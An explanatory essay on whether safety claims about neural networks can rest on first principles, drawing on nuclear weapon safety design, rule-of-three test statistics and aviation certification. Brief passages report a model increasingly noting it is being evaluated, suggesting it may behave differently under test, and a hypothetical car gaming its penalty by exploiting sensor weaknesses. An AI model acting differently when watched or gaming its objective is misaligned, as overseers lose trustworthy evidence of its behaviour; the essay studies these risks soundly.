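# Can safety claims about neural networks rest on first principles rather than testing?

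## What a first-principles safety claim is

A safety claim states that a system will not show a named harmful behaviour under stated conditions, or will show it no more often than a stated rate. Engineers support most such claims with tests and operating records. For some systems they also argue from first principles, using known laws or inherent properties to predict how a component will respond, even in untested situations. For example, American weapon designers hold that a bomb in a fuel fire will not produce a nuclear explosion. One reason is that a component the bomb needs in order to fire melts before the barrier around it gives way. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, have no melting point, so a first-principles safety claim about one would have to rest on some other property that makes its behaviour predictable.

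The question has become practical because people now propose AI for systems whose safety standards engineers wrote for physical devices. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Isabelle Williams reports that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decision-making in parts of the nuclear enterprise. She notes that past safety reviews could assume that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately, and she warns that both assumptions may fail for AI.

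The pace is easy to overstate. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp describe nuclear uses of AI as a lower priority at the Pentagon for now, although work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems continues. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the United States is modernising those command systems and that its early-warning systems already automate part of the work of detecting and tracking launches. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, a safety engineer observes that no false alarm in nuclear command systems led to a loss over fifty years, credits this mostly to very conservative engineering, and worries that the temptation to use newer, less trustworthy techniques will be too great.

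### Behaviour, conditions and rate

The requirements for American nuclear weapons show what a complete safety claim looks like. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, an order approved in August 2026, the behaviour to be prevented is a premature nuclear detonation, defined as a release of nuclear energy equivalent to at least four pounds of TNT in about a millionth of a second. The order divides the conditions into normal and abnormal environments. The weapon will meet normal environments in ordinary storage, transport and service, and must survive them in working order. An abnormal environment, such as a crash or a fire, may ruin the weapon but must not make it unsafe. The probability of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal environments, or one in a million per credible accident in abnormal ones.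 Both limits apply until the weapon receives the inputs that enable it.

The unit attached to a rate matters as much as the number. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how agencies in the 1960s quoted probabilities without specifying whether they applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Some assumed that an accident had already happened and others did not, so it was unclear whether a given design met its target. Carl Walske, assistant to the Secretary of Defense for atomic energy, fixed the wording in 1968, and his two limits survive almost unchanged in the U.S. Department of Energy's 2026 order. Neither limit is zero, and the department acknowledges in the order that the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee.

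### First principles in Sandia's sense

Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, looks to physics and chemistry to meet these limits. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) defines first principles as inherent physical and chemical characteristics, such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength, that give a predictable response to a specified stimulus. This definition is looser than the usual one in physics, where a first-principles calculation starts from fundamental equations and uses no measured properties of the material. Sandia's engineers can measure the melting temperature, provided that every properly made sample shares it.

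Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, describe how a nuclear weapon is designed to stay safe in a fire. The weapon fires when a capacitor, which stores electric charge, releases its energy and sets off the detonators. Designers enclose the critical parts in a barrier that keeps out stray energy. Mechanical switches called stronglinks act as doors in the barrier, and each opens only on receiving a specific pattern, often of 24 steps, that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. A hot enough fire will destroy any barrier, so the designers make the capacitor from materials with a relatively low melting temperature and, ideally, place it beside the switch so that both heat up together. In a jet-fuel fire, the capacitor melts and permanently stops working. If the barrier later fails and lets energy through, nothing inside can store that energy and fire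 the detonators. Engineers call the part that fails early a weaklink. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares the arrangement to a race between an ice cream bar and a steel lock in the same fire.

The melting argument covers only heat. If a fallen power line touches the weapon without starting a fire, the weaklink (the ice cream in Wolfgang's picture) stays frozen, and safety depends on the switches alone. Even with heat, the switch could fail first. In the first generation of these devices the capacitor was not always close to the switch, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could defeat the switch before the capacitor failed. *Probability of loss of assured safety in temperature dependent systems* (Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf, 2006) therefore treats the order of failure as a matter of chance and derives the probability that the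 switch fails before the weaklink.

Physics alone does not yield the figure of one in a million either. Sandia's designers typically use three safety subsystems, two for accidents and one for normal conditions, and credit each with failing no more than once in a thousand. If the subsystems fail independently, the probabilities multiply, so two give one in a million and three give one in a billion. Weaver explains that engineers claim these rates with no underground weapon tests and only limited non-nuclear ones, and that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, writes that Sandia asserts that it meets the requirements based on first-principles design, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement, because a standard test programme cannot prove that it does. The claim therefore rests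 partly on the physical argument, and much of the rest depends on the judgement that the subsystems are independent.

### What the physical argument adds

Donnell calls a response predictable when knowledge and experience make it certain to happen, and he requires that knowledge to concern attributes that engineers can identify, analyse, test, control and verify. The capacitor qualifies because engineers can identify the property that matters, measure it on samples and check that the factory reproduces it. Similarly, they build stronglinks from mechanical parts because these behave very predictably in an accident (Sandia Lab News, 2013).

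The prediction also covers accidents that nobody listed. In 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and burned with five nuclear weapons on board. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, which Wolfgang says the designers had not anticipated. A designer who works from a list of accidents has to extend it after every such surprise, but a melting temperature does not depend on how the fire began. Donnell therefore asks for a design that is safe in any accident, including those its designers did not foresee.

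It also matters whether a failure makes the weapon more or less likely to fire. Many older bombs relied on switches that small motors drove from the aircraft's 28-volt supply. Weaver explains that in a crash, a loose wire could deliver the same voltage and move the switch to its armed position. By contrast, a stronglink that receives a wrong pattern locks permanently in the safe state, and a melted capacitor does not recover, so damage to these parts leaves the weapon unable to fire.

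Engineers learned all this by experiment, after an earlier physical argument had failed. In the 1950s they assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and open the circuit, and that a short to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Plummer and Greenwood describe how they built large probability tables and elaborate fault trees on those assumptions. In the late 1960s a new safety group at Sandia began to study how the parts behaved in fires and other accidents. Circuit boards melted and shorted to new places, impacts could force switches closed, and wires on opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact. The group displayed the results to managers and defence officials in a "burned board room", and Weaver writes that a new plan for assuring safety was in place within two years.

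Solder melts at a known temperature, but the earlier engineers were wrong about what the molten solder would do next. Plummer and Greenwood trace the error to the hope that melted solder and charred insulation would act as a safety feature in an accident, when designers should have engineered the response deliberately.

### Neurons, weights, training and language models

Neural networks are built very differently. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) defines machine learning as enabling computers to perform tasks without explicit instructions, often by generalising from patterns in data.

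A neural network is a long formula that turns input numbers into output numbers. It consists of many copies of a simple unit, the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. In a common version, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, the neuron outputs this total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if a neuron has weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 1, the inputs 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the output is 2. The inputs 2 and 4 give 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, so the output is 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Replacing negative totals with zero lets a large enough network approximate very complicated relationships. Otherwise, any stack of layers would reduce to a single layer of weighted sums. The biggest networks have many billions of weights, a term that usually includes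 the added constants.

People choose a neural network's layout, its training data and how error is measured, and a training program sets the weights. The program starts from random values, runs the network on an example and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then uses calculus to find, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly that way. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

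A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a page-long answer takes hundreds of runs. Developers usually train the model further, on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

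A safety claim about such a model needs the same three parts as the claim about the bomb. It might state that the model will give workable instructions for making a nerve agent in no more than one in a million conversations with the public. The behaviour is hard to define because no measurable threshold like four pounds of TNT determines whether a text counts as workable instructions. The conditions are harder still to define, since they include people who deliberately search for wording that gets past the model's training. Even for nuclear weapons, the U.S. Department of Energy publishes no probability limit for deliberate misuse. It sets a limit of one in a million for accidents, but for misuse it asks designers to block or delay an unauthorised detonation, and it keeps the delay times classified.

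Developers can read every weight in a network exactly, so in that respect they know it better than Sandia's engineers know any capacitor. But the general way to find out what the network will output on a new input is to run it, which is a test. To argue from first principles in Donnell's sense, developers would have to predict the output without running the network.

### Three meanings of "grounded in first principles"

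Sandia's case for the capacitor combines three kinds of support. The melting temperature holds for every sample of the material, the comparison between capacitor and barrier applies to one particular weapon, and a designer chose the arrangement so that the capacitor would fail early. For a neural network, one kind of support can be present without the others, and people who speak of grounding a safety claim in first principles may mean any one of them.

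Some people mean a theorem about one fixed network. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, so the network is a definite formula that mathematicians can prove things about. For example, if both inputs to the small neuron above lie between 0 and 1, the total is largest when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, which gives 1.5, and smallest when the first is 0 and the second is 1, which gives 0. This proves that the output lies between 0 and 1.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range, without any testing. Such a theorem covers only the inputs it assumes, and it no longer applies once developers retrain the network. Somebody also has to show that an output of at most 1.5 is safe, and for a language model that may be the hardest step.

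Others mean a law that covers every network with a given layout, trained in a given way on a given amount of data. It would apply to a network before anyone looked at the weights, and it might limit the rate of errors in use or predict what training will produce. This kind of claim is the most like a melting temperature, which a designer can look up without heating the particular piece of metal. Such a law would probably lack the detail that many safety claims need. A safety claim often concerns one rare and specific error, and a law that fixes a network's average error leaves open which errors make up the average.

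An argument from design predicts that a part will respond in a certain way because somebody put it there to do so and chose its properties to match. An engineer can argue this way about the capacitor but not about the molten solder. In an ordinary trained network, no engineer chose any individual weight for a purpose, so critics conclude that the argument has no basis. People who want to keep it can try to work out, after training, what mechanism the weights carry out, and argue from that mechanism. Or they can leave the network unexplained and argue from the hardware and software around it, which people did design.

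## Why testing alone cannot support the strongest claims

A developer could test the model many times without relying on theorems or laws. If it never gives workable nerve-agent instructions, the results support an upper limit on how often it will. The more trials there are, the lower that limit.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians call the value of p at which this probability is 0.05 the 95% upper limit, because any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical article, credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983, and urges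 surgeons to learn it so that they do not call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

At 95% confidence, a hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. They assumed that failures arrive at an unknown constant rate λ, so that the probability of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). An observer with no prior knowledge treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, high values of λ become unlikely, and the observer's belief about λ follows the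 curve t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging e^(−λt) over that curve gives the probability of surviving t more hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only even odds of another thousand. Littlewood and Strigini concede that this way of representing ignorance is unrealistic, but they note that classical statistical methods generally give results within a factor of ten. The same curve puts the 95% upper limit on λ at 3/t₀, which matches the surgeons' rule.

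Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that a required failure probability below one in a billion per hour prompted their work. The best-known requirement of this kind is in aviation. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that none should occur in the whole operating life of an aircraft type, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put at 100 million to a billion flights. They calculate that a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. Even if the system completed that testing without a failure, it would have only a 50% chance of completing the next billion hours without one. A 95% chance would require 19 billion hours of failure-free testing.

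Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA by a different route. They calculated that if a system may fail in at most one in a billion ten-hour missions, testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

Those figures assume that a test takes as long as real use, but Butler and Finelli point out that some systems can be tested faster. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same requirement takes 1.32 years of testing. Language models are closer to this case than to an autopilot, because developers can run thousands of copies in parallel and do not have to wait for a user to type. Running three million test conversations would be a large job but possible. The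 number of trials is therefore a weaker objection to a claim of one failure in a million conversations than to a claim of one in a billion, and most of the difficulty lies in making the trials representative of real use.

Fixing failures as testing finds them does not remove the need for very long tests either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system whose programmers repaired each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time between failures that the testers could claim. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct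 way to rule that out is another long test without failures. This problem is worse for a neural network, because the usual repair is more training, which can change all the weights at once.

### What prior confidence adds

Regulators certify aircraft without 115,000 years of testing, and the aircraft's safety record justifies this. Engineers also examine how the system works and how they built it, so they have some basis for confidence before testing begins.

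Conservative Bayesian inference combines that examination with tests. Suppose engineers are 95% confident, before testing, that a program contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby state that n hours without a failure then make another 10n clean hours likely. They do not derive the factor of ten, but a worst-case calculation shows where it comes from. The method is conservative because it assigns the remaining 5% to the worst kind of faulty program, with a fault rare enough to slip through the test and common enough to appear soon afterwards. For these numbers, the worst fault appears about once in 4n hours. It has a 79% chance of staying hidden for n hours, and then a 91% chance of appearing in the next 10n. Multiplying both by 5%, and allowing for what the clean test has already ruled out, gives a risk of about 3.6%. The chance of 10n more clean hours is therefore at least 96%, compared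 with one in eleven for the ignorant observer.

Very little of that 96% comes from the tests. An engineer who is 95% sure that a program has no faults is at least 95% sure, before any testing, that it will survive any period. If the engineer starts at 50%, the same calculation guarantees only about 60% for the next 10n hours. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who concludes after 1,000 hours without a failure that a system will probably run for a million must have put the chance of that at almost 50% from the start.

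Prior confidence also lets developers spread testing over a system's life. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the few aircraft flying in the first year will log 100,000 hours in total. With the tenfold factor, 10,000 hours of tests cover that year, and the first year's failure-free flying then helps cover the second. They accept that the earliest users bear more risk than later ones, but argue that the risk is tolerable throughout.

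For a neural network, that 95% confidence is hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby think the necessary understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a network's inner workings by experiment. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing obstacle detection for trains, goes further and claims that an AI system will always have shortcomings. If so, nobody can be 95% confident that a language model has no faults. Someone might still be 95% confident that it has no fault of one named kind, such as a tendency to explain how to make nerve agents, but that confidence would need a basis other than the tests whose results it is meant to extend.

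### What a valid test of an AI model requires

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use, that somebody can tell a pass from a failure, that the trials are independent, and that the system stays the same. Each assumption is hard to meet for ordinary software and harder for a language model.

A system's operational profile is the mix of situations it meets in use. Wiesbrock uses a simple example to show how much measured accuracy depends on this mix. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs gets 95% of the cats right and 85% of the dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both counted correctly, but with the proportions in which the animals actually live in Germany, the figure is 90.7%.

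Nobody has a complete record of what people ask language models, so testers have to assume a mix of tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two. Zhao also describes an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Adversaries make it even harder to predict which prompts a model will receive, because when one finds a wording that works, others can copy it. Three million ordinary conversations would contain few such attempts, and none that used a wording nobody had yet invented.

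Testers also need a reliable way to judge each result. Human raters disagree, and Zhao notes that language models used as judges favour longer answers and answers like their own. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, testers need six million clean conversations instead of three million to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. If it raises a false alarm once in a thousand conversations, experts must check about 3,000 false alarms by hand for every three million conversations. The most serious case is a judge that always misses the same kind of failure, such as instructions that look harmless to anyone but a chemist, because no number of trials will reveal it.

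Trials are not independent when they share a cause. Turns in one conversation depend on each other, and so do requests that draw on the same retrieved document. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent responses can carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials. A tester who generates a million variations on a few hundred prompts may learn little more than they would from the few hundred prompts alone.

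The system must also stay unchanged after testing. Zhao cites work that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat test evidence as expired once developers change the model, the documents it draws on or the software tools it can use. Applied strictly, this requires a developer who updates a model every few weeks to repeat the three million trials after each update.

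Unlike a capacitor, a language model may be able to tell from its input that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. The figure does not show that the model behaved better because it recognised the tests, and it leaves out any cases in which the model recognised a test without writing so. But if behaviour does depend on signs of a test, good test results show only how the model behaves in situations that look like tests. More trials of the same kind would not help, because they would also look like tests.

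### What developers rely on now, and where it is enough

Developers' current safety claims rest mainly on tests. The system cards they publish with new models consist largely of test results, such as how often the model refused harmful requests, what outside experts could get it to do and how it scored on dangerous tasks. Reliability engineers who want stricter practice also ask for better tests. Pan and colleagues require measured results for the exact configuration a company deploys, and written records of every change. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome much of the recent work on making AI more reliable but say it does not amount to assurance, which needs a justified limit on how often the system will fail.

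Tests often measure something other than what a safety claim is about. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks by using software tools, on two sets of tasks. They scored consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the models' stated confidence separately from average success, and found that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. They also left safety out of their overall score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look good on average.

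Testing a claim about a modest failure rate takes few samples. Zhao's sample claim for a customer-support model that handles billing disputes is that, at 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong billing advice. By the rule of three, about 120 conversations without a serious failure would support it. A company can draw conversations from its own records, have staff judge them and repeat the test after each update. If the claim is wrong, the company will learn of the error from complaints and can correct the bill.

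British nuclear regulators once set a similar limit for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini report that the regulators' guidelines never allowed anyone to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for a safety-critical program, and plants needed separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. Showing that a program meets that limit takes 30,000 representative demands without a failure. Testing can support a claim when the permitted failure rate is modest and people can detect and undo the harm, but not a claim such as the nerve-agent one, where the permitted rate is tiny, adversaries choose the inputs and a single failure may be irreversible.

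### Why a test of an alloy carries over

A defender of testing can reply that physics rests on tests too. Sandia's engineers rely on a melting temperature that somebody measured on samples. If a few samples are enough for a metal, it seems unfair to require three million conversations to test a model.

A melting test on one piece of an alloy shows how other pieces with the same composition will melt, because melting behaviour depends on composition, which a factory can control and an inspector can measure without melting the part. The conditions that matter are also few and known. Some steels, for example, turn brittle suddenly and dangerously in the cold, but engineers can find this change by cooling samples step by step, because temperature is a single number. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers use this regularity to test a part under more stress than it will ever face and infer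 that it will survive ordinary service.

They argue that software usually lacks the two things this inference needs, a smooth response and a known stress factor. Programs fail on particular combinations of events, and making the inputs "harder" in some general sense does not reliably produce those combinations. Neural networks differ from conventional programs in that sufficiently small changes to the input numbers of a typical network produce only small changes in its output. But the changes may need to be smaller than a person can see. Wiesbrock mentions a well-known image of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon. For text, there is no obvious scale on which one request is slightly more dangerous than another.

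Copies of a network's weights are identical, whereas two metal castings always differ slightly. Testing one copy of a network therefore in effect tests them all, apart from the random choice of words and small differences in how computers round numbers. But the result does not by itself extend to a new input or to a network with different weights.

Applying a test result to a new input would require the tested and untested inputs to share a property known to determine the answer. This could be a proven limit on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly, or a mechanism inside the network that researchers have identified and shown to handle both inputs. Applying the result to a retrained copy would require a set of measurable training conditions, similar to a factory's control over the composition of its material, and evidence that networks trained under those conditions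 always come out alike in the respect that matters for safety.

A good track record is a weak substitute for that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion of a development method and then sees it produce n successful products in n attempts. For this observer, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company has trained ten models by one recipe and all ten met its safety standard, the eleventh has an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of meeting it. Even this figure assumes that the eleventh model is the same kind of thing as the first ten. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software products to support that assumption, and developers usually change the data, network size or training method between models.

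## The objection that trained weights have no design intent

An engineer can explain the capacitor in a bomb by the purpose its designer gave it, but nobody can explain a weight in a trained network that way. Some safety engineers conclude that nobody can make a strong safety claim about such a network, however well it does in tests.

### The argument in three premises

Bloomfield and Rushby come close to stating this argument in full. Where a system may fail less than once in a billion uses, they want tests backed by a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how its design removes them, and they doubt that anyone can have this for a learned component. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

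1. Strong assurance needs a reason why the system is safe, and a record of safe behaviour is not such a reason.
2. In an engineered system, the reason runs from a requirement to a specification (a precise statement of what a component must and must not do), and from the specification to the part that carries it out.
3. Training sets a network's weights without assigning any of them to a requirement.

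Civil aviation gives the clearest example of tracing design intent from requirement to part. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how developers do this under DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software. They link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. This practice, called traceability, lets a reviewer find the code for any requirement and the requirement for any line of code. A reviewer can also identify extraneous code, because it traces back to no requirement.

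A trace shows which code implements a requirement, but the requirement itself may be wrong. In their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make this step explicit by replacing the claim that a component has some property, such as being safe, with the claim that it meets a list of requirements. Anyone using the templates must then show separately that the list is well-defined, complete and valid.

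Durand and colleagues give three reasons why tracing fails for a learned model. First, the model often contains millions of weights, and different subsets of them matter for different inputs, so nobody can follow the effect of a single weight. Second, the weights' values do not come from physics or from a requirement, unlike those in the program that steadies an aircraft's heading. Third, the intermediate layers represent the data in ways that nobody can match to requirements. The problem is not limited to tracing. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, cite an analysis of automotive software in which about 40% of the established safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models.

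### The Overarching Properties

A rule about lines of code is a poor test of a neural network, which has hardly any, so it helps to consider the rule's purpose. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, invited specialists to a workshop that began a search for a few general properties behind its detailed rules. They settled on three, called the Overarching Properties. Holloway (2019) explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA guide, that a product with all three should deserve approval, whatever technology it uses.

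The property called Intent requires that the written record of what the product should do correctly and completely capture what the people responsible for the product want, including safety assessors and regulators. Correctness means that the product does what the record describes under all known normal and abnormal operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product the record does not call for has no effect that would undermine the safety assessment.

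Innocuity is needed because a system can include things the record does not call for. Holloway explains that engineers often reuse an existing component when they need only some of its functions. They also make design decisions that create new requirements, and somebody has to check those for hazards.

Holloway treats the sufficiency of the three properties for approval as an assumption that has not yet been conclusively demonstrated, and he stresses that his guide is not official guidance. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a 2021 literature review, found the properties harder to enforce than a checklist and saw little sign of wide adoption. However, Daw and Holloway argue in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the properties restate what safety standards for cars, railways and medical devices already aim at.

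### A pedestrian detector

Imagine a car with a network that marks the position of every pedestrian in a camera image, so that the car can brake for them.

Specifying design intent is already difficult. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the main safety standard for automotive electronics, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) grant that developers can completely state the top-level requirement to identify the pedestrians whom the car must avoid harming. It is harder to specify what a pedestrian looks like. A definition based on legs and upright posture excludes a person in a wheelchair, a child in a carnival costume and a man lying in the road, but includes a life-size figure on a bus-stop poster. Salay and colleagues call the task perhaps "inherently unspecifiable". They cite evidence that rules capture human categories only in part, and that people also need examples to convey them.

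Developers therefore collect images, have people mark the pedestrians, and use the collection in place of a specification. The collection is necessarily incomplete, because even a million images are only a sample of what a camera can encounter. Developers can still specify some rules. Salay and colleagues suggest requiring that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall, which would remove some false alarms, such as a bridge pillar mistaken for a pedestrian. The rule would not prevent the more dangerous error of missing a pedestrian.

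The missing specification also weakens any claim to Correctness. Salay and colleagues observe that if the training images are the record of intended behaviour, the trained network is correct by construction, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Checking it against those images therefore verifies very little. Developers instead check it against images they held back from training, where it normally makes some errors. This gives them an error rate on a sample, which has the limits already shown for testing.

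Innocuity is the hardest property to establish for trained weights. Suppose that most pedestrians in the training images were on zebra crossings. The network might depend on the stripes and miss people who cross elsewhere. Nobody specified that dependence, and a reviewer cannot find it by looking for surplus code, because the weights that respond to legs may also respond to stripes. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, concludes that the learning phase could introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual engineering activities neither measure nor prevent, so engineers cannot guarantee its absence.

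That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Daw and Holloway describe a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that the data represented real use, but they did establish Innocuity. The study treated the monitor as a Level D function. Aviation grades functions by the harm a failure could do, with Level A for catastrophic failures and Level D for minor ones. It is presumably easier to show that unrequired behaviour is harmless when even a failure of the required behaviour does little damage, which is not the case for a pedestrian detector that controls the brakes.

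### Where a developer's intent might survive training

Defenders of trained networks can reply that developers make many deliberate choices during training, and that any of these choices might provide the design intent that the individual weights lack.

Designers choose the objective, for instance, which is the measure of error that training reduces. If they count a missed pedestrian as ten times worse than a false alarm, they have expressed a safety priority. But a network can score well on this measure without doing what the designers wanted. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that loses points for driving too close to other vehicles and learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that short distances never register. Mohseni and colleagues describe the general problem as a mismatch between the designer's objectives and what the model learned.

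Developers express more detailed intent through the data. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by French industrial engineers and researchers, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) note that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component, while instructions determine the behaviour of a conventional one, so it is natural to trace requirements to data. If a requirement mentions wheelchair users at night, developers can point to the images they collected for it. Durand and colleagues recommend putting those images under the same version control as engineering drawings.

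This gives a reviewer something to inspect, but the trace stops at the training set. Each image changes many weights, and the final value of each weight depends on thousands of images. Salay and colleagues add that any internal structure researchers find in a trained network emerged during training and is unstable, since retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. A reviewer can confirm that the training set includes the wheelchair images, but this doesn't show whether the network acquired the ability they were meant to teach.

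In a short paper for Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues' *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán asked where such a trace should end. They saw three possibilities: the training examples, a human-interpretable model of the network, or a "safety cage" built around it. They left the choice to future research.

A network's layout can reflect design intent in a stronger sense. Many image networks apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture. Designers chose this so that a pedestrian on the left would produce much the same internal response as one on the right, and the layout largely ensures this whatever values training gives the weights. A designer can also limit the last step of a steering network so that it can never command more than 30 degrees. Designers chose both properties deliberately, and both survive retraining,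 but they are very general. No known layout guarantees that a network detects pedestrians, let alone that a language model withholds instructions for a nerve agent.

Language models have one more candidate, the published specification. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe in ordinary language how the companies want their models to behave. In the terms of the Overarching Properties, such a document is a record of desired behaviour, which is more than the makers of a pedestrian detector usually have. Reviewers can check it for gaps and errors, which helps with Intent. It does not show that the model behaves as described, because the developers still convey its contents through training. It also does not show that the model learned nothing else.

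None of these replies refutes the premise that training assigns no individual weight to a requirement, but the premise is narrower than it may seem. There is plenty of design intent around a trained network, and some of it has guaranteed effects, but nothing links the detailed requirements to the weights.

### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has built its approach around the link to data. Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. They divide the aircraft's requirements into requirements for systems and then parts down the left side, and verify the parts, the systems and the aircraft up the right side. EASA and the company Daedalean proposed a W, two Vs in a row, and called the process learning assurance.

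According to Durand and colleagues, developers train and verify the model in the first V, repeating both steps until its performance is satisfactory. This stage includes checks on the data, and EASA and Daedalean proposed a tool for judging whether a data set is complete enough. In the second V, engineers implement the trained model and verify the implementation in the traditional way. They can do this rigorously because the trained model is an exact formula, which serves as the specification for the software that runs it.

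The second V therefore restores part of the chain, because a reviewer can check that the aircraft's computer calculates what the trained model prescribes. The gap remains at the middle of the W, where developers accept a model because it performed well enough on data they had set aside. Good data management makes that result more trustworthy, but it is still a test result, with the same limits on how rare a failure it can rule out.

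European guidance still leaves much of the method to developers, and EASA's objectives do not prescribe the tools for meeting them. According to the *MLEAP Final Report*, the agency has updated the W-shaped process over successive versions of its concept paper and started a separate project to recommend methods and tools. Methods for one of the earliest steps, specifying the conditions in which the system and its network will operate, are still under development in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

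Industry is writing a standard to go with this guidance. EUROCAE, a European body, and SAE International, an American one, are drafting it together under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments from August to mid-September of that year, and EUROCAE has listed a target publication date of 31 December 2026. In slides on the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) restricted the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. They also restricted it to functions up to Level C, which excludes those whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A chatbot would fall outside the scope because its developers train it partly on ratings of its own answers.

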